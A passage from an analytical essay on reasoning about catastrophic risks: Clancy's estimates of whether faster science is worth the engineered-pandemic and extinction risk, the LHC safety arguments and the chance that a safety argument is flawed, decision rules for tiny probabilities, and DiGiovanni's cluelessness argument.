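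Extinction is by far the least likely of these outcomes, but it accounts for about 60% of the added mortality in the experts' column. The expert figure therefore depends mostly on 14 people's estimates of extinction, which they had debated less than the main question because the organizers asked about it only in a survey after the tournament.

Even so, both mortality figures are below the break-even level, the experts' by a factor of about three and the superforecasters' by about 60. In the model with slowing medical progress, a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving $69 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, if there is no new danger. This falls to $68 with the superforecasters' figures and $48 with the experts'. If an engineered pandemic is counted only as a cause of death, faster science does more good than harm on either forecast.

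### The effect of discounting

The break-even mortality barely changes if the danger begins next year instead of in 15 years, but it is much more sensitive to the discount rate. Clancy gives future people the same moral weight as people alive today. He discounts the future because he assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help to predict what a year of science would do. Most of that 2% is the chance that AI transforms society. After such a change, he counts no further benefit or harm from the extra year.

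The chance that the old trends still hold is 0.98^15, or 74%, after 15 years and 22% after 74 years. Discounting therefore reduces the benefits much more than the danger. Clancy considers 2% cautious, because the tournament's forecasts imply a rate between 0.05% and 0.7%. But he acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that someone might ask why he didn't choose 5%.

At 5%, the weights fall to 46% for the danger and 2% for the benefits. Putting that rate into Clancy's simpler model lowers the break-even mortality from 0.15% to about 0.014%, which is below the experts' forecast. Using their forecast, faster science goes from net beneficial to net harmful at a rate slightly under 4%. The narrow range of 0.13% to 0.15% therefore depends on the world staying recognizable long enough for the benefits to arrive. Clancy's rate implies about a 28% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and someone who thinks it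 much more likely could reach the opposite conclusion without considering extinction.

### Adding human extinction

Discounting for unpredictability makes little sense for extinction. Nobody can predict what a science policy will do in a thousand years, but if humanity dies out, it will certainly still be extinct then. Clancy therefore added a separate term for the loss of the future. Let e be the yearly probability of extinction in the time of perils, and let F be the value of the future that extinction would destroy. F is measured in years of present world welfare, meaning 8 billion people living for a year as they do now. To a close approximation, a year of science is worthwhile if

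benefit to income and health, minus ordinary pandemic losses > e × F.

With the superforecasters' figures, the left side is about 0.03 years of present world welfare, or 11 days. Dividing 0.03 by 1 in 625,000 gives a break-even F of about 19,000 years. With the experts' figures, the left side is 8 days and the break-even F is 95 years. Clancy's simpler model, in which the health benefits are much larger, raises the break-even values to about 91,000 and 470 years.

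The range from 95 to 91,000 is wide mainly because the two groups' extinction forecasts differ by a factor of about 140. The rest comes from the benefits, which differ by a factor of about seven between the least and most favorable cases.

The same relation gives a break-even probability of extinction for any value of the future:

| Value of the future, F | Break-even yearly probability of extinction | Verdict with superforecasters' figures | Verdict with experts' figures |
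|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 in 1,650 | Good | Good |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 33,000 | Good | Harmful |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 330,000 | Good | Harmful |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 3.3 million | Harmful | Harmful |

The second column uses a benefit of 11 days. Using 8 days instead lowers each probability by about a third but changes none of the verdicts.

If we compute the break-even probability first, we can see which disagreements matter. Someone who values the future at 50 years or at 100,000 years doesn't need to know which group of forecasters is right, because both forecasts fall on the same side of break-even. At 1,000 or 10,000 years the forecasts fall on opposite sides, so the choice of forecaster determines whether faster science looks beneficial or harmful on net.

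People can reasonably disagree about F. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. If incomes grow by 1% a year and the population stays constant, discounting the future by 0.2% a year gives an F of about 1,750 years. A discount rate of 1.1%, which the US government has recommended for very long-run effects, gives about 130 years. With either value, faster science is harmful on the experts' figures and good on the superforecasters', at least in the model with slowing medical progress.

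Someone who gives humanity even a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy can value its future at more than a million years. The break-even probability is then about 1 in 33 million a year, far below what a forecasting tournament can measure. Clancy finds it strange to base large decisions on the quantities people know least about.

### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy gives the superforecasters about a 3 in 4 chance of being closer to the truth than the experts. One of three reasons is that the tournament rewarded people for predicting what others would say, and those who did this best gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. However, predicting other people's answers is a different skill from predicting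 events.

He also suspects that the experts are pessimists in general. The third of participants who worried most about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or a similar natural event would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third who worried least gave 0.01%, although these events have nothing to do with AI. People who expect disasters may be more likely to choose a career studying them.

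The third reason is past accuracy. In a 2014 report, experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Their estimates added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, with a midpoint of 2.75, but only one seems to have occurred. This is weak evidence, because if attacks were independent and the midpoint was correct, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 24%.

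Newer evidence favors the superforecasters a little more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked people to predict the results of a randomized trial that tested whether language models improved participants' laboratory skills. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. But predicting an experiment that ends within months is a limited test of judgment about extinction, and good short-term forecasters may be no better than others at predicting events that have never happened.

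### Whether science can shorten the danger or reduce it

In the model so far, only an outside change, such as transformative AI, ends the time of perils. Science might end it instead, for example with lamps that disinfect indoor air or with much better medicines. Suppose the danger begins after 15 years of progress at today's speed and ends after 65. If science moves 10% faster, the danger runs from about year 13.6 to year 59.1, so it lasts 45.5 years instead of 50. But if AI ends the danger in year 65 however fast science moves, the danger lasts 51.4 years. Whether faster science raises or lowers the risk of extinction therefore depends on what ends the danger.

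Some evidence suggests researchers would respond quickly. Roughly 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about COVID-19, a disease that had barely existed a few months earlier. The biosecurity experts' forecasts also imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic falls from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% afterwards, if society has not been transformed by then. But Clancy told 80,000 Hours that AIDS took a long time to bring under control despite a surge in funding, and that the vaccines that helped end the COVID-19 emergency drew on decades of earlier research.

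Better scientific institutions might also reduce the danger in each year of the time of perils. Clancy assumes this period lasts about 50 years on average, since there is a 2% chance each year of leaving it. An extra year adds about 2% to humanity's total exposure, so a lasting 2% cut in the yearly risk of extinction would offset it. He estimates that a year of medical progress cuts ordinary mortality by only 0.26%. Applying that cut to extinction raises the break-even F from 95 to 111 years on the experts' figures, too small a change to settle the question. A program aimed at pandemics might achieve much more than general science does.

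### How AI has changed the inputs

In 2022, the tournament's participants had to guess how far AI would lower the barriers to biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* later addressed this more directly, asking 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The security organization NTI, which consulted 21 experts in late 2025, reports that language models now perform at an expert level in biological domains, though this does not mean they have every capability in the forecasting question.

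An epidemic with 100,000 deaths kills about 0.001% of humanity, so these percentages are not comparable with Clancy's added mortality. The increase of 1.2 percentage points would reach his break-even level of 0.13% only if the average epidemic killed about 11% of humanity, or almost 900 million people. The newer forecasts are therefore alarming, but they do not contradict his result for mortality. They also provide little information about the risk of extinction, which determines whether faster science does more good than harm for anyone who puts a high value on the future.

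After seeing the laboratory trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their forecasts converged, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The trial dates from mid-2025, so it does not measure what later models can do. The forecasters also said an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from using language models.

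AI may also weaken the link between academic science and the danger. If researchers have already published the necessary biology, and progress in AI determines when people can misuse it, pausing science would not delay the time of perils. Clancy finds that faster science is then good at any level of danger short of certain death, because it still brings income and health but no longer brings the danger forward. Recent progress in AI could therefore make pandemics more likely even as academic science contributes less to the risk. It also makes a rapid transformation of society more plausible, which justifies a higher discount rate and so reduces the value of benefits that take 74 years to arrive.

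### Clancy's verdict and a 6% chance of harm

Clancy's own estimates are a 25% chance that the experts are right about the danger, a 50% chance that science still affects when the danger begins, and a 50% chance that faster science cannot end it sooner. He multiplies these to get about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction, and concludes that faster science is very probably good.

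Even with a 94% chance of being right, the expected value of faster science could be negative, because the losses in the other 6% could be much larger than the gains, as Clancy points out. Multiplying 6.25% by the experts' yearly extinction risk gives about 1 in 70,000. At that risk, the expected loss would exceed the benefit of 11 days if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. This calculation leaves out the cases in which faster science lowers the risk of extinction. Clancy considers these equally likely, and they could offset some or all of the loss. He declines to do such a calculation because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far from experience.

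He recommends treating faster science and protection against pandemics as separate goals and funding both, just as a government can promote economic growth and subsidize clean energy. This is sensible if the protection is funded and works, but much less reassuring if donors pay for the acceleration and leave the protection to somebody else. The 2% figure gives a rough standard. On Clancy's assumptions, funders would need to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% for each year they bring science forward, and maintain that cut for as long as the danger lasts, to leave humanity's chance of survival unchanged.

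## The Large Hadron Collider and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, accelerates two beams of protons almost to the speed of light and makes them collide. CERN's reviewers concluded that this is safe. If they were wrong, the harm could include the death of everyone on Earth. No collider has ever caused such a disaster, so its probability has to be estimated entirely from argument, whereas forecasters who estimate the danger of engineered pandemics can at least start from past epidemics.

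### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

The debate began with an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which collides the nuclei of heavy atoms such as gold.

One fear was that a collision could create a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third. If the strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could attract nuclei, convert them into strange matter and keep growing. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), many years might pass before it overtook the planet, so a collider could appear safe long after the fatal collision.

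Another possibility is that empty space is not in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision might then start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

Most concern about the LHC focused on black holes. Under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC cannot make any, but some theories add extra dimensions of space that make gravity much stronger at tiny distances. In those theories, colliding protons might form microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate almost instantly by emitting particles, a process called Hawking radiation. If it didn't evaporate, it might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow the planet.

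### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles from space, some of which hit the Earth with far more energy than any collider can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the official CERN assessment, estimates that about 250,000 cosmic rays strike the Earth every second in collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's, or more than 3 × 10^22 since the planet formed. The LHC's two main detectors were expected to record about 2 × 10^17 collisions over their lifetime. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs, and the Sun about a billion.

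The physicist Robert Jaffe and his colleagues applied the same reasoning to the Moon in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have struck the Moon's surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving very fast and may fly straight through the Earth. In a collider the beams meet head-on, and some of the products may be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

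Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed this gap for black holes with three layers of argument:

1. Any black hole that colliding particles can form should also be able to decay back into particles, in about 10^-27 seconds.
2. If black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth and the Sun would already have trapped many of them, without visible harm. A black hole could lose its charge only through a process that relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation.
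3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, the outcome would depend on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If this is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, cosmic rays would have created black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones. Astronomers observe such stars that are more than a billion years old.

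The two ranges in the third layer overlap, so no dangerous distance is left. For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues added evidence from RHIC, where collisions behaved like a furnace at over a trillion degrees. They compared the chance of a strangelet forming there to the chance of an ice cube forming in a furnace, and they expected the LHC to be even less likely to produce strangelets.

According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on evaporation through Hawking radiation to dismiss the risk from black holes, whereas its 2008 assessment relied on cosmic rays. The newer argument is stronger because it would hold even if black holes did not evaporate, and nobody has directly observed Hawking radiation. But this means CERN had declared the LHC safe five years before anyone worked out the argument it now relies on most.

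### What a probability of one in a billion leaves out

Suppose that a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and ¬A means that the argument has a flaw. The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one. The total is

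0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk.

Almost all of this comes from the second term, so a lower figure in the report would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk at Oxford in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw stayed the same, the total would still be one in a million. The same applies to a claim that catastrophe is impossible, such as the statement by Ellis and colleagues that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger."

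The result depends just as much on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is the hardest number to estimate. If that chance were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only two in a billion. Even if the argument failed, a disaster would still require that strange matter be stable, that negatively charged strangelets be possible, and that a collider be able to make them. If we guess that each condition has a 1 in 10 chance, the overall chance is 1 in 1,000. Many physicists would put it far lower, but they would need arguments that do not depend on the one that failed.

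### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on P(¬A) in the record of scientific mistakes. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers. Under a statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff gave about 1% to 2% of drugs in the wrong dose, although lives were at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

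These figures make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look reasonable or even low, but they are an imperfect guide. Many reviewers have checked the collider arguments far more closely than they would an average medical paper, and a rounding error rarely reverses a conclusion. However, the calculation that Arnon Dar and colleagues made for RHIC took about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

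An argument can also fail because its model of the world is too narrow, even when the arithmetic is careful. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected between 4 and 8 megatons, but it released 15. They understood the underlying physics but had neglected one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were leading scientists who knew the stakes were high, so the case is good evidence that expertise does not prevent such errors. It is weaker evidence about colliders, because the designers were already planning a huge explosion and misjudged its size by a factor of two to four.

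The case for RHIC's safety had a flaw of its own. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, published when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) noted that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because every observer would find that their own planet had survived even if such disasters were common. They tried to repair the argument using the ages of planets and stars and the date of the Earth's formation. If disasters were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year.

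The physicist Adrian Kent objected to this repair in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He argued that a strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so the date of its formation shows nothing about how common such disasters are. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. The objection has much less force there, because a region of space that had already decayed could never form a planet. Kent also argued that their figure of one in a trillion relied on an optimistic comparison between colliders and nature, and that cautious assumptions would make it 100 times weaker. Kent's objections did not reveal any danger, but they show how easily experts can overlook an error in an argument of this type.

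### Why a flaw raises the estimate, and how a second argument lowers it

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a safety argument raises the estimated risk when the reported probability is very small. If a report gives one in a billion, the true figure can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. One objection is that a flaw makes the risk more uncertain without making it higher, since the mistake might have led the report to overstate the danger. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities.

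Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. A collider is different because physicists have described specific mechanisms by which it might do harm.

Any safety argument could be flawed, but adding a second one can reduce the danger. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when the arguments fail is 1 in 1,000, the second argument lowers the risk from argument failure from one in a million to one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's three layers work roughly this way, and Ord and colleagues praise them for it.

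This protection depends on the arguments being independent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share an error, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Some overlap is likely in practice. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent found several ways the observational evidence could fail to rule out a dangerous strangelet. These problems did not affect the theoretical arguments, but he later pointed out that the observational bounds themselves rely on theory. Mangano co-wrote both the CERN assessment and the paper its black hole argument relies on, and four of the assessment's five authors worked at CERN.

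Ord and colleagues then asked what would make the LHC's risk acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe that killed all 6.5 billion people alive in 2008 would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good grounds for assuming a figure that low and called for more analysis. They were criticizing the evidence available at the time, and did not claim that the LHC was likely to do harm.

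### Counting expected deaths

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calculated the expected number of deaths at the upper limits that Jaffe's and Dar's teams had put on the risk from ten years of RHIC, using a population of 6 billion:

| Upper limit on the probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion (Jaffe's team, least cautious assumptions) | 0.12 |
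| 1 in 50 million (Dar's team, main result) | 120 |
| 1 in 500,000 (Dar's team, slow destruction of the Earth) | 12,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (Jaffe's team, most cautious assumptions) | 60,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. Kent argued that the limits alone should not have reassured anyone. Governments would not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and under most theories of risk, a small chance of a very large loss is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average. Jaffe's team said in the first version of their paper that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error," but they withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it. Kent later wrote that if the risk had been exactly at their limits, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Using the 95% standard behind the rule of three would triple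 those limits.

Kent also compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people below one in a million a year. By the same standard, the risk of an accident that would kill everyone would have to be below about 1 in 10^15 a year. If a billion years of future generations count as well, it would have to be below 1 in 10^22, and no safety argument could plausibly be that reliable.

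The best reason to use expected value is that it gives consistent answers when small risks add up. The chance that a single car trip ends in a fatal crash is tiny, but people who ignored it on every trip would never wear seatbelts, and many more would die. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* reports that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use everyday cases like this to defend taking small probabilities seriously. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that is certain to save one person with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If many donors chose the second, and their results were independent, they would save about ten times as many people as if they had all chosen the first. This reason is weaker for colliders than for donations, because humanity can go extinct only once and the risk can't average out over many cases.

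Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, extends the reasoning of Ord and colleagues. He argues that being 99% confident in a model with low stakes does not make the expected stakes low, because the remaining 1% may include a model in which the stakes are enormous. He adds that the argument fails if another possibility with equally high stakes cancels this one out. That exception matters for colliders because, as Kent concedes, basic physics might lead to a discovery that saves many future lives, and the chance of this need not be small compared with 1 in 10^15. At such tiny probabilities, expected value could favor either running the collider or banning it.

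### Refusing any risk of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject this kind of weighing when the harm is ruin, meaning a loss that is total and irreversible for everyone. First, they argue, ruin lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite, and even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Second, anyone who accepts one such risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next, and the risks accumulate. If each experiment carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 experiments and 95% after 30,000.

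They would therefore ban an action suspected of risking global ruin until its supporters showed with near-certainty that it was safe. They limit the rule to harms that can spread worldwide. By their account, it covers genetically modified crops but not small-scale nuclear power, because damage from a reactor accident stays local.

The argument from repetition is a strong reason to set a limit on total risk over time instead of judging each experiment alone. However, ruin becomes certain only if the risk per experiment doesn't fall quickly enough. If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 and halved with each experiment, the total would never exceed 1 in 5,000.

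The claim that ruin has infinite cost is harder to defend. Banning research may also carry some risk of ruin, for example by delaying a defense against asteroids. If both choices have an infinite expected cost, the rule cannot rank them. Taleb and colleagues also describe a rise in the probability of ruin from 10^-40 to 10^-30 as hardly worrying, which is inconsistent with an infinite cost and shows that in practice they too disregard some probabilities for being small enough. They treat the Earth's survival through trillions of natural shocks as evidence that such shocks are safe. This resembles the cosmic-ray argument and has the weakness that Tegmark and Bostrom identified.

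The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar infinity in 2009 without assuming that any particular disaster has an infinite cost. He was writing about climate change, where limited data leave a heavy tail of very high warming. In a simplified version, each disaster ten times as costly as the last is a tenth as likely. Each then adds the same amount to the expected loss, so if the list never ends, the total has no limit. In Weitzman's model, the losses grow without limit because each dollar becomes more valuable as people approach having nothing, so society should be willing to pay almost anything today to reduce the risk. The main reply, from the economist William Nordhaus among others, is that this result requires both a heavy enough tail and an unlimited value on avoiding total ruin. People accept small risks of death for modest benefits, which suggests they do not place an unlimited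 value on avoiding ruin. If the worst loss is capped, the expected loss is finite, but it can depend heavily on where the analyst sets the cap.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers would avoid these infinities by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Bradley Monton defends this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, and Nicholas Smith has defended a related one. Monton's examples include the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Someone who maximized expected value would pay any price to play and would almost certainly end up poor. Pascal's Mugging is a similar case, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet.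 If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, however much you doubt the promise.

Ignoring every risk below a fixed threshold causes problems too. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a million laboratories each run an experiment with an independent 1 in 2 million chance of destroying the world. Each laboratory can ignore its own risk, but the chance that at least one experiment destroys the world is about 39%. Whether a risk can be ignored also depends on how people describe it, since they can split one risk above the threshold into several below it by listing its causes separately.

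Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every way of handling tiny probabilities of enormous gains or losses has a serious drawback. In an invented example, losing one day of life for certain seems better than a 99% chance of losing ten days, which seems better than a 98% chance of losing 100 days, and so on. Each step makes the loss ten times larger and its probability 1% smaller, so after 2,000 steps the chance of any loss is about 1 in 540 million. Someone who agrees with every step should accept the certain loss of a day to avoid that chance. Anyone who refuses must either say that at some step a 1% lower probability outweighs a tenfold larger loss, or deny that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

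Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a more modest case for ignoring small probabilities, based on the limits of evidence. If nobody can tell a probability of 10^-15 from zero, that figure should not dominate a decision, however exact it looks. This is reasonable for Pascal's Mugging. For a collider, the threshold for ignoring a risk has to apply to the total probability of disaster, allowing for the chance that the safety argument is wrong. A threshold of one in 100 million would exclude the report's estimate of one in a billion, but not the estimate of one in a million that allows for a flaw in the argument.

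### Setting a limit before the next collider

Physicists have found no sign of microscopic black holes at the LHC, according to *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024). CERN's proposed successor to the LHC would reach about seven times the LHC's design energy. A study of its safety found that in models with more than six dimensions, a stable black hole would take longer than the lifetime of the solar system to grow large. The cosmic-ray counts would also need redoing, because cosmic rays need about 50 times as much energy to match the new collider as to match the LHC, and such rays are much rarer.

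Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and including experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggest having separate groups repeat the calculations, and having a "red team" argue that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively.

Their formula shows how reliable such checks would have to be. Suppose society tolerates at most one expected death among 8 billion people, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if every safety argument fails. The chance that they all fail must then be below about 1 in 8 million. If two independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 1 million, which is eight times too high. A third such argument would be enough, provided the chance of an error common to all three was also below 1 in 8 million.

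## Whether any action stays clearly good once unknown harms are counted

Physicists can describe a strangelet, and polio planners could describe an outbreak, so people could at least try to estimate how likely each was. But people discovered such harms one at a time and may not have found them all. If one overlooked tail can reverse the judgment of an action, another that nobody has thought of may reverse it again.

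The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that, once all consequences count, this problem undermines every claim that one action does more good than another. In June 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited critiques of his argument. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for a solution or a decisive objection. The site received 76 essays and published a selection in August during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (EA Forum, 2026).

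### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness about the consequences of an action. In the first, simple cluelessness, the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Suppose you hold a door open for a stranger. The short delay may change whom the stranger meets, which children are born and whether one of them becomes a tyrant, but letting the door close could just as easily have such results. The small known benefit of holding the door therefore makes it the better choice.

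Complex cluelessness arises when we have real reasons both for and against thinking an action does good overall, and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets save children from malaria, which may change the size of the future population. More people could mean more innovation or more strain on scarce resources, and either effect could matter more than the lives saved.

If two options are exactly balanced, adding $1 of benefit to one makes it better, but if nobody can rank them, the extra dollar usually doesn't settle which is better.

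One way to represent uncertainty about unknown harms is to use a set of probability distributions, each a reasonable reading of the evidence, instead of a single one. An action then has a range of expected values. Suppose a project has a known benefit of 10, and reasonable estimates of its indirect effects run from −1,000 to +1,000. Its expected value lies between −990 and +1,010. Raising the known benefit to 15 shifts the range to −985 to +1,015, which still includes zero.

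Under the maximality rule, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every distribution in the set. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argued that many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed are hard to reconcile with the combination of this rule and the overwhelming importance of indirect effects.

### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni extends the problem to outcomes that people never think of or can describe only in broad terms, such as "humanity settles other planets", which could cover both wonderful and terrible futures. He calls both kinds of ignorance unawareness.

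He says that someone *c-prefers* A to B if the reason for preferring A is an impartial altruistic comparison of the possible consequences, one that counts everybody affected, anywhere and at any time. His argument has three premises:

1. To be justified in c-preferring A to B, you must in some sense expect that an idealized version of yourself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
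2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. The actions are then incomparable.
3. Because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in c-preferring any action to any other.

A simplified version of one of his examples shows how a left tail can leave a comparison undecided even when its probability is known. Suppose a project moves 10 percentage points of probability from a mediocre future to a good one. As a side effect, it moves one point from the mediocre future to a terrible one. The change in expected value is

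0.10 × (good − mediocre) − 0.01 × (mediocre − terrible).

The project is ten times as likely to help as to harm, so it breaks even in expectation if the terrible future is ten times as far below the mediocre one as the good future is above it. If reasonable estimates of that ratio run from 1 to 100, the project's expected value could be positive or negative.

After the competition, DiGiovanni corrected several misreadings. He requires people only to have an expectation about what their idealized self would conclude, not to know it. He accepts that there are reasons to c-prefer some actions, but denies that the balance of reasons favors any of them. He thinks informal judgments can be justified if the grounds for them are better than the grounds for the opposite judgment. He also says the difficulty comes mainly from effects that people picture only roughly and for which the evidence is ambiguous,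 so it would remain even if we ignored every effect nobody has thought of.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. DiGiovanni supports it by noting that nobody has experience of shaping the very long-run future, and that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reverse earlier verdicts. He accepts that everyday decisions also involve unawareness, but thinks it is mild enough there that many comparisons still hold. The formula for errors in a collider's safety argument does not solve this problem, because it needs an estimate of the harm if the argument fails, and he denies that anyone has a justified estimate of that kind for all consequences together.

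### Do the unknown effects cancel or resemble the known ones?

The simplest reply is that unknown harms and benefits cancel out, as they do when you hold a door open. DiGiovanni answers that they stop cancelling once somebody discovers a new consideration. An unexpected harm is also evidence about the harms still undiscovered, and it would be a coincidence if the reasons for optimism exactly offset that evidence.

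This answer is incomplete, because an estimate can be zero today even if any news will change it. A fair bet on a coin toss is worth nothing on average beforehand, but it always ends in a gain or a loss. DiGiovanni makes a better point, that claiming an exact balance requires a justification. A coin's symmetry provides one, but nobody has a comparable reason to expect symmetry among the unknown effects of a new technology or a large charity.

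Another reply treats the known considerations as a fair sample of all of them. If eight of the ten known considerations favor a project, perhaps most of the unknown ones do too. But people tend to discover the considerations they look for or find interesting. If favorable considerations were four times as easy to discover as unfavorable ones, we should expect a count of eight to two even if the full set were evenly split. Objections could instead be easier to find, because people may notice the harms of acting more readily than the harms of failing to act. DiGiovanni thinks the direction of the net bias is unclear, and that this is no reason to treat it as zero.

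Past successes might be a better guide. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who promotes peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection without knowing most of what we now know. That altruist would have done well by today's standards, which suggests these aims are still good choices. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence, but points out that success over two centuries of human history may not carry over to a much larger scale. He adds that the record already looks worse if farmed animals count, since stability may have helped factory farming grow.

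### Rules of thumb

Many people respond to unknown harms by following simple rules, such as keeping promises or not using harmful means to reach a good end. DiGiovanni's *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* discusses two arguments for this. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, observes that obeying common-sense morality often seems to lead to unexpectedly good outcomes, and violating it to bad ones. The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen make the statistical argument that a simple rule may do better than a complicated model, which can fit accidents in its data and then predict badly.

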